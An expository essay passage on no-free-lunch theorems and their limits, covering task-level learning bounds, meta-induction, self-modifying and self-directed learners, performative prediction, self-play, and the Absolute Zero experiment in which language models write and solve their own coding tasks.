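A simplified case shows how many tasks this might take. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate biases, and each has an error rate between 0 and 1 on every task, measured on examples not used for training. The bound for empirical risk minimization then applies with tasks in place of examples. After n tasks, the chosen bias's expected error on a new task exceeds the best candidate's by at most √(ln 1,000 / (2n)). This bound is 19 percentage points after 100 tasks and 1.9 after 10,000. With a million candidates, the bound after 10,000 tasks is only 2.6 points.

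Baxter's theorem is compatible with the meta-level theorem. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, the problems are independent draws from a fixed uniform distribution, so Baxter's assumption holds. The learner correctly finds that no candidate beats chance on unseen inputs. Baxter's theorem guarantees that the learner will find a good bias only if the collection it searches contains one.

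The guarantee also covers only new tasks from the same environment. TabPFN's training on artificial tables from a single program resembles Baxter's model. A bound of this kind could show that TabPFN will do well on more tables from that program, but not that it will do well on a hospital's records.

### When the tasks drift

The distribution of real tasks can change over time. Schmidhuber gives an example in his earlier paper. In trial n, an agent may open either a left box containing 100n Swiss francs or a right box containing 2^n. The left box is better in the first nine trials, with 900 francs against 512 in the ninth. In the tenth, the right box is better, with 1,024 francs against 1,000. An agent that repeats its most successful choice therefore opens the wrong box in the tenth trial, which it could have avoided by working out the rule. A changing environment can still be predictable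 if the change follows a pattern that the learner can find.

If the change is slow but unpredictable, the learner can rely only on recent tasks. Suppose again that there are 1,000 candidate biases, and that each one's expected error can change by up to 0.001 percentage points from one task to the next. If the learner uses only the last n tasks, drift adds at most 0.001 × (n + 1) points to the earlier bound. The total is 6.9 points for the last 1,000 tasks and 11.9 for the last 10,000. It is lowest, at about 6.2 points, for the last 2,050 tasks. More experience cannot lower it further, whereas without drift the bound would shrink towards zero.

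*Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* (Pentina and Lampert, 2015) extends the theory to tasks from the same environment that depend on one another, and to environments that change in a consistent way. In the second case, the learner learns how to carry knowledge from one task to the next. Both results still require a stable relationship between past and future tasks. None of these bounds automatically covers a learner that influences which tasks it will meet.

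### Schurz's meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposes a learner, the meta-inductivist, that needs no assumptions about how problems arrive. It has access to a set of prediction methods and can see how well each has done so far. It predicts a weighted average of their forecasts, giving more weight to the more successful methods. Schurz argues that this is the best available strategy whatever the world is like, because in the long run the meta-inductivist does at least as well as any method it has access to.

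The averaging is essential. Suppose a learner instead copies whichever of two methods, A and B, has been right more often, and copies A if they are tied. If B is right in odd rounds and A in even rounds, the learner is wrong every time, although A and B are each right half the time.

A learner can avoid this by taking a weighted average of the methods' forecasts. Suppose each forecast can be any number from 0 to 1 and its loss is its distance from the true bit. A standard rule for weighting K methods over T rounds then has a total loss at most √(T ln K / 2) above that of the best method. With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, that is at most about 0.011 per round. The bound holds for every sequence, including one designed to make the learner do badly. A self-improving system could use the same rule to weight its candidate learning methods without assuming that its tasks come from any fixed distribution.

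Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts such guarantees but denies that they solve Hume's problem. Every method still has an expected loss of 1/2 on the next bit when the loss is averaged over all sequences. The guarantees concern how far one method can fall behind another on the same sequence, which he calls a head-to-head distinction. He thinks this gives no reason to prefer either method under conventional Bayesian decision theory. He adds that scientists compare only a few theories and rarely switch between them, so the guarantees have little bearing on scientific practice. This objection is weaker for a computer program, which could compare thousands of methods and adjust their weights after every observation.

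Wolpert also insists that his argument doesn't depend on a uniform prior, since the algorithms still tie when he averages over all priors. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies, much as Sterkenburg and Grünwald do, that this average amounts to a uniform prior over priors. He also points out that the uniform prior gives zero probability to the set of infinite sequences in which meta-induction beats an inferior method in the long run. There are uncountably many of these sequences, and they are the ones in which intelligent prediction can succeed. He sees no reason to exclude them before there is any evidence.

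Part of the dispute is a misunderstanding. Wolpert believes Schurz recommends a prior in which every overall frequency of ones is equally likely, and objects that this contradicts thousands of experiments in statistical physics. Schurz says he never recommended that prior. He adds that by a prior he means what it is reasonable to believe before seeing evidence, whereas the physics concerns objective probabilities.

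Their disagreement about anti-cross-validation is more substantial. Wolpert shows that under some priors anti-cross-validation beats random guessing while cross-validation does worse than guessing. He concludes that the success of some method doesn't guarantee that cross-validation will succeed. Schurz agrees, but says his own guarantee covers only methods whose predictions the learner can see. A meta-inductivist that can see the predictions of anti-cross-validation will in the long run do as well as anti-cross-validation wherever it is the best method.

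Someone could then construct a new method that does the opposite of this larger learner, so no set of methods will include every possible rival. Schurz's guarantee also doesn't ensure success, because the meta-inductivist may predict badly if all the available methods do.

Wolpert is right that someone certain of the uniform prior has no reason to adopt meta-induction. But anyone who thinks that one of the available methods might keep succeeding has a good reason to adopt it, because the possible gain grows with every round and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Schurz accepts a small short-run loss and argues that protection against large losses justifies it.

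### Learners that enlarge their own hypothesis class

The learners in Baxter's and Schurz's results choose from a fixed collection, but a self-modifying system could add to its own. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) proves that such a system keeps the guarantees of learning theory that hold for any distribution of examples if and only if there is a single upper limit on the capacity (the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension) of all the hypothesis classes it could reach by modifying itself. If capacity can grow without limit, changes that increase the system's immediate utility can make it unable to learn tasks it could previously learn.

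This can happen if the system judges changes by how well they fit its training data. A larger class that includes the old one always fits the data at least as well, so no enlargement looks harmful. But a class whose functions each take b bits to specify can contain 2^b functions. With 100,000 examples, the bound for empirical risk minimization is then √(b ln 2 / 200,000). This is 0.8 percentage points for 20 bits, 5.9 for 1,000 bits and 59 for 100,000 bits, which is too loose to be useful.

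A system that gathers data as it grows can avoid this. With 100 million examples, the bound for 100,000 bits is 1.9 points. The theorem's fixed limit is needed for a stronger guarantee, that the same number of examples is enough for every target the system might face. Without such a limit, a system can still have useful guarantees for functions with short descriptions, however many longer ones it adds. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a learner that relies on a preference for certain functions, such as those with short descriptions, may still overfit unless the preference happens to suit the problem. Large neural networks often predict well without a guarantee, so losing one doesn't mean that learning will fail.

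The safeguard proposed in the 2025 paper is to accept a change only if it improves performance on held-out data and keeps capacity within a set limit. Held-out data become less reliable with repeated use, because a system that tests enough changes will accept some by luck. Suppose it tests 1,000 changes in turn on the same 10,000 held-out examples, accepts exactly ten, and learns from each test only whether to accept the change. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose the ten, and so at most that many possible final programs. By the same kind of bound, the final program's true error is expected to exceed its held-out error by at most 5.2 percentage points. If the system could accept any number of the 1,000 changes, the bound would be 19 points. A system that modifies itself can therefore keep a useful guarantee if it accepts few changes relative to the amount of held-out data, or collects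 new examples as it goes.

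## Learners that change which problems they face

The bounds for learning which problems to expect mostly assume that the learner can only observe the supply of problems. But many learners also influence it. A forecasting company turns away customers whose data it can't predict, a chemist plans her next experiment around her current theory, and a program can write its own training exercises. The no-free-lunch theorems for search assume that the learner has no such influence.

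### Where the proof uses the assumption

Wolpert replaces P(f | a, m), the probability of meeting problem f given the algorithm a and the number of evaluations m, with P(f). This assumes that the algorithm doesn't affect which problems it meets, so every algorithm has the same prior. If that prior is block uniform, all algorithms perform equally well on average. Without the replacement, each algorithm has its own prior, and the proof no longer holds.

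In the example of four points with one target, a forward scan needs 2.5 evaluations on average. Suppose four sealed boxes contain the four possible functions in random order, and the learner chooses which box to open. Its choice affects which function it gets, but every box is equally likely to contain each function, so the average is still 2.5.

Now suppose the learner can restrict the target to points 1 and 2. Its prior changes from (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) to (½, ½, 0, 0), and the forward scan needs 1.5 evaluations on average. A learner that scans backward would need 3.5 on the same two functions, but it could also average 1.5 by restricting the target to points 3 and 4. Each learner gains because its problems now depend on its method, not because one pair of functions is easier than the other.

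A learner can also gain by finding easier problems. Suppose learner A obtains problems in which two of the four points are targets, learner B obtains problems with only one target, and all arrangements of the targets are equally likely in both cases. Both priors are block uniform, so neither learner can do better by changing its search order. But A needs 1.67 evaluations on average to find a target, while B needs 2.5. Block uniformity guarantees that algorithms perform equally well on average only if they all face the same prior.

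Influence helps only if the learner knows what its actions do. Suppose one lever puts the target in the first half and another puts it in the second half, but the learner doesn't know which is which. If it pulls a lever at random and scans forward, it averages 1.5 or 3.5 evaluations with equal probability, or 2.5 overall. Once it finds the first target, it knows what each lever does and can average 1.5 from then on. Its average over ten problems is then 1.6.

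This works only if each lever keeps having the same effect. If a coin toss decides before each problem which lever does what, the average stays at 2.5 however long the learner practises. A learner that can influence its problems therefore still needs some regularity in the world, because its actions must affect those problems consistently.

### Problems that change by themselves

Problems can also change without the learner's influence, and this alone doesn't defeat the theorems. In 1997, Wolpert and Macready proved a second theorem for functions that change during the search. The search starts with a given function, and a rule turns it into a new function before each later evaluation. The theorem averages over all possible rules instead of all possible functions. Each rule must be a bijection, which means it never turns two different functions into the same one.

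The proof again depends on counting. If there are N possible functions, there are N! bijections, and (N − 1)! of them turn the current function into any particular new one. Averaged over all bijections, the next function is therefore equally likely to be any of the N, whatever the current one is. Earlier evaluations give no information about later ones, so all algorithms perform equally well on the later ones on average. Wolpert and Macready leave out the first evaluation because the starting function is fixed, and one algorithm may happen to start at a better point than another. The result holds whether they score each point by its value when the algorithm evaluated it or by its value at the end of the search.

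Algorithms can perform differently if the problem changes by one particular rule. In Wolpert and Macready's example, the whole function shifts by one place after each evaluation. Suppose that after each loaf, every setting on the baker's oven takes the score of the setting before it, and the first takes the score of the last. A baker who moves up one setting each time gets the same score for every loaf. If she moves down instead, she gets the original score of a different setting each time. If every initial assignment of scores to settings is equally likely, her chance of scoring a 5 within three loaves is 20% if she moves up and 49% if she moves down. Once she has a 5, though, she can keep getting 5s by moving up.

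Wolpert and Macready require bijections because other rules could narrow the functions down to a region where some algorithms do better than others. They call this a bias in favour of those algorithms and leave its analysis to future work. For example, they exclude a rule that moves any target in the second half of the four points to the first half, because it turns four functions into two. A learner that reshapes its problems to suit its own methods narrows them in a similar way, so the 1997 theorem doesn't apply to it.

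### Hibbard's theorem on environments that react

The rules in the 1997 theorem also can't react to what the algorithm does. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves a no-free-lunch theorem for environments that respond to an agent's actions. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. The environment is a finite-state machine, a table that lists the next state, the observation and the reward for every combination of state and action. The agent's actions therefore influence which choices it faces later.

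Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. Hibbard considers a version that gives equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. If no environment can ever return to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, which is the plain average of the possible rewards.

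A two-step environment shows why. The agent chooses between two actions, its choice determines which of two new states comes next, and it chooses between two actions there. The three states have two actions each, so the table lists six rewards. If each reward is 0 or 1, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible tables. Any agent collects exactly two of the six rewards, and each of the four possible results (0 then 0, 0 then 1, and so on) occurs in 16 of the tables. Every agent therefore averages one point out of two, even though it chooses which state it faces at the second step.

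Hibbard's general proof pairs environments whose tables differ in only one reward. The agent can reach the state with that reward at most once, so it must behave identically in both environments until it collects the reward. Every reward is therefore equally likely at every step.

The condition that states never repeat is essential, because agents can do better by learning when the same situation comes up again, even if all environments have equal weight. Suppose an environment has only one state, and each of two actions has a fixed reward of 0 or 1. There are four such environments, all equally likely. Over ten rounds, an agent that repeats an action after a 1 and switches after a 0 collects 7.25 points on average. An agent that always takes the same action averages 5, and one that switches after a 1 and repeats after a 0 averages 2.75.

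Hibbard defends the condition by arguing from the second law of thermodynamics that the universe never returns to exactly the same state, since an irreversible process is presumably always happening somewhere. Even so, agents need not perform equally well in the real world, because the theorem also requires all environments to have equal weight. Hibbard points out that people predict the future by noticing that a situation resembles earlier ones. He concludes that a useful measure of intelligence must give more weight to environments whose past behaviour helps to predict their future behaviour.

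His theorem shows that influencing its problems isn't enough for a learner to escape the no-free-lunch theorems. If the world is equally likely to respond in every possible way, influence doesn't help. This applies to the levers that a coin toss reconnects before every problem, but not to levers that keep working the same way. A system that builds its own tools or training exercises needs only levers that keep working the same way.

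### Free lunches in self-play

In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready found that algorithms can perform differently even under a uniform prior when a system trains by playing against itself. In self-play, the system runs a series of training games between different strategies and then chooses one as its champion. The champion then faces an opponent that the system doesn't control. Wolpert and Macready score the champion by its worst result against any reply from that opponent.

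In their smallest example, the player has two strategies, the opponent has two replies to each, and each of the four combinations has either a high payoff (a win) or a low one (a loss). The 16 possible games are equally likely, and a strategy is unbeatable if it wins against both replies.

Suppose the system can play two training games. If it ignores the results and always picks the same champion, that champion is unbeatable in 4 of the 16 games. If it tries each strategy once and picks one that won, the champion is unbeatable in 6. If it tests the first strategy against both replies and switches to the second unless the first won both times, the champion is unbeatable in 7. No method can do better, because the other nine games have no unbeatable strategy.

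In this example, P(f) stays uniform and doesn't depend on the learner. The two training plans also produce the same results equally often, since each gets two wins in 4 of the 16 games. But two wins for one strategy prove it is unbeatable, while one win for each strategy leaves both with an untested reply. The original theorem assumes that we can calculate an algorithm's score from the values it has sampled. Here the score also depends on payoffs the system may never have sampled, so its choice of which payoffs to sample matters.

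Testing every reply to one strategy is also the better plan when there are more strategies, but the champion is still weak. Suppose there are ten strategies with ten replies each, and the payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By Wolpert and Macready's formulas, a champion chosen without any training has an expected worst payoff of 0.091. After ten training games, the expected worst payoff is 0.100 if the system tests one reply to each strategy, and 0.123 if it tests all ten replies to a single strategy. Under the uniform prior, the system can't generalise from one strategy's results to the others. Programs that reach a high level in Go by self-play must rely on the much richer structure of a real game.

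The free lunch also requires a champion. Wolpert and Macready find that the no-free-lunch theorem still holds for populations of species that evolve in response to one another, as long as the same conditions never recur exactly. Biologists typically study how common each species becomes, which they can calculate from what has already happened. So adaptive opponents alone do not create a difference between algorithms. But Wolpert and Macready add that the theorem may fail if the goal is to design an organism that will survive a later change in its ecosystem, because that later period serves as the final opponent.

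### Predictions that change what they predict

The fixed-distribution assumption also fails when people react to a prediction. If a bank's model rates a customer as risky, the bank may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on data drawn from its own D(θ), rather than from a distribution given in advance.

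One natural response is to retrain the model on the new data, deploy it, and repeat. The process settles when the model is already the best one for the data its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

Retraining provably converges to a single stable model if the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model. The number ε limits this reaction: changing the parameters by some amount shifts the data by at most ε times that amount. The loss function must be strongly convex, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere, and smooth, with a slope that changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data. Retraining then converges whenever ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

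For example, suppose a bakery posts a forecast of its morning queue, and some customers stay away if the forecast is high. On average, the queue is 60 minus half the forecast. With squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so retraining should converge. A forecast of 60 produces an average queue of 30, which becomes the next forecast and produces a queue of 45. Later forecasts settle at 40, where the forecast matches the average queue. If the average queue is instead 100 minus 1.5 times the forecast, a forecast of 40 is still stable, but ε is 1.5. Starting from 50, the forecasts go to 25, 62.5, 6.25 and about 91, moving further from 40 each time.

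A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest performative risk. In the first bakery, suppose the standard deviation of the queue is half its average length. The stable forecast of 40 then has an expected squared error of 400. A forecast of about 42 deters some customers, which reduces the average queue to about 39 and the expected squared error to 389. This forecast overstates the average queue by about three people, but shorter queues vary less, and the drop in variance outweighs the error from overstating.

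The theorem guarantees only that the retraining process will settle down, not that the model will become more accurate. It also assumes that the distribution of data depends on the model in a fixed way, so the same model always produces the same distribution. The learner with two levers likewise needed each lever to keep doing the same thing.

### Practice problems and test problems

A system that scores well on problems it has chosen may be no better at the problems other people give it. This objection, which the bakery's forecast illustrates, applies to everything a learner gains by changing its problems. A student who drops every difficult course, for example, will get better marks without learning more.

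The objection is right about some of the gains described so far. When the forward scanner moves the target to the first two points, it becomes no better at finding targets anywhere else. Whether this matters depends on what the scores are for. If the baker sells the ovens that don't suit her method, she will bake better bread, which may be all she wants, but the sale won't help her find the best setting for ovens that customers bring to her. People often solve practical problems by changing them, for example by paving roads instead of building cars that can cross any field. This makes them better at getting what they want, but it isn't evidence that they have become better at solving problems in general.

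The objection is weaker if the learner chooses only its practice problems and somebody else sets the test. Suppose an oven has 1,000 settings and burns bread at every setting above some unknown point. A customer picks a setting, and the baker must say whether bread will burn at it. A baker who always practices at the middle of the remaining range can find the burning point with ten loaves and then answer correctly for any setting the customer picks. If someone else picks her practice settings at random, about 167 possible positions for that point remain on average after ten loaves.

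This works because the bread burns at every setting above a single point. If every pattern of burnt and unburnt settings were equally likely, she would learn nothing from ten practice loaves about the other 990 settings, whichever ten she chose. More generally, if the test problems have a block-uniform prior that doesn't depend on the learner, the learner can't improve its search on them by practising on problems it chooses, however much it practises. Well-chosen practice can help when the test problems have structure, but we have to find out how much by experiment.

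### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models that write their own training tasks. The main experiments used two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, one general and one specialised in computer code. Each model started with a single example, a program that returns its input, and no other problems or answers.

Every task is based on a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Zhao and colleagues note that infinitely many programs fit any such set of examples, the same difficulty as in the counting proof for supervised learning. They deal with it by having the model add a short message to guide the solver. The solver sees half of the examples,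 and its program must also give the right outputs for the other half.

The same model writes the tasks and solves them. A computer runs each proposed program to check that it works and to find the correct output, so the model doesn't mark its own answers. Zhao and colleagues then use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. A correct solution earns 1 point. A new task earns nothing if the model solves it on every attempt or on none, and otherwise earns 1 minus the success rate. For example, a task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75 points, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125.

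This rule prevents the model from improving its score by writing easy tasks. Zhao and colleagues say that it rewards tasks of moderate difficulty most, but their formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

They then tested the models on three public coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which they used for training. The table shows average scores as percentages. The overall score gives coding and mathematics equal weight.

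| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General model after training | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Code model before training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code model after training | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Both models improved on problems that other people had set, and they improved most in mathematics, although all their practice was in coding. Similar models that other researchers had trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

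The code model also scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 human-written examples. This lead is less certain than the improvement over the starting model. Two of the mathematics tests have only 30 questions each, so one question on either changes the overall score by about 0.28 points. Specialised practice still had an advantage. A model trained on 484,000 human-chosen examples scored 45.8 in mathematics, compared with the code model's 39.1, but only 37.2 in coding.

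Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the general model gained from learning to choose its tasks. When they trained it only to solve tasks, while still prompting it to write them, its overall score was 45.4 instead of 46.8. So 5.6 of the 7 points it gained did not depend on rewarding it for good tasks. The score fell further, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the model its earlier tasks with a request for something different. Variety may matter more than finding the right level of difficulty. But the model wrote its own tasks in all the experiments, so they don't show how it would have done with the same amount of practice on a fixed set of programming tasks.

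Models that were more capable to begin with gained more. Among the code models, overall scores rose by 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests similar to the practice tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps. A model gets no reward for writing tasks that it always or never solves, so a small model may run out of new tasks that it can sometimes solve. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their results don't show where the larger models would level off.

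The name *Absolute Zero* refers to the absence of human-written data in this stage of training. The models had already learned from a large amount of human text and code, so they started with a strong inductive bias towards the kinds of problems in the tests. When training started from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, the overall score rose only from 16.0 to 19.2, while an existing method that uses human-written problems reached 20.5.

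The experiment also depends on a computer that can check every answer easily and reliably. Zhao and colleagues suggest that formal mathematics, simulators or the real world could provide the checks instead. In medicine or chemistry, a system could still choose its own practice problems, but it would often have to run an experiment to check its answers.
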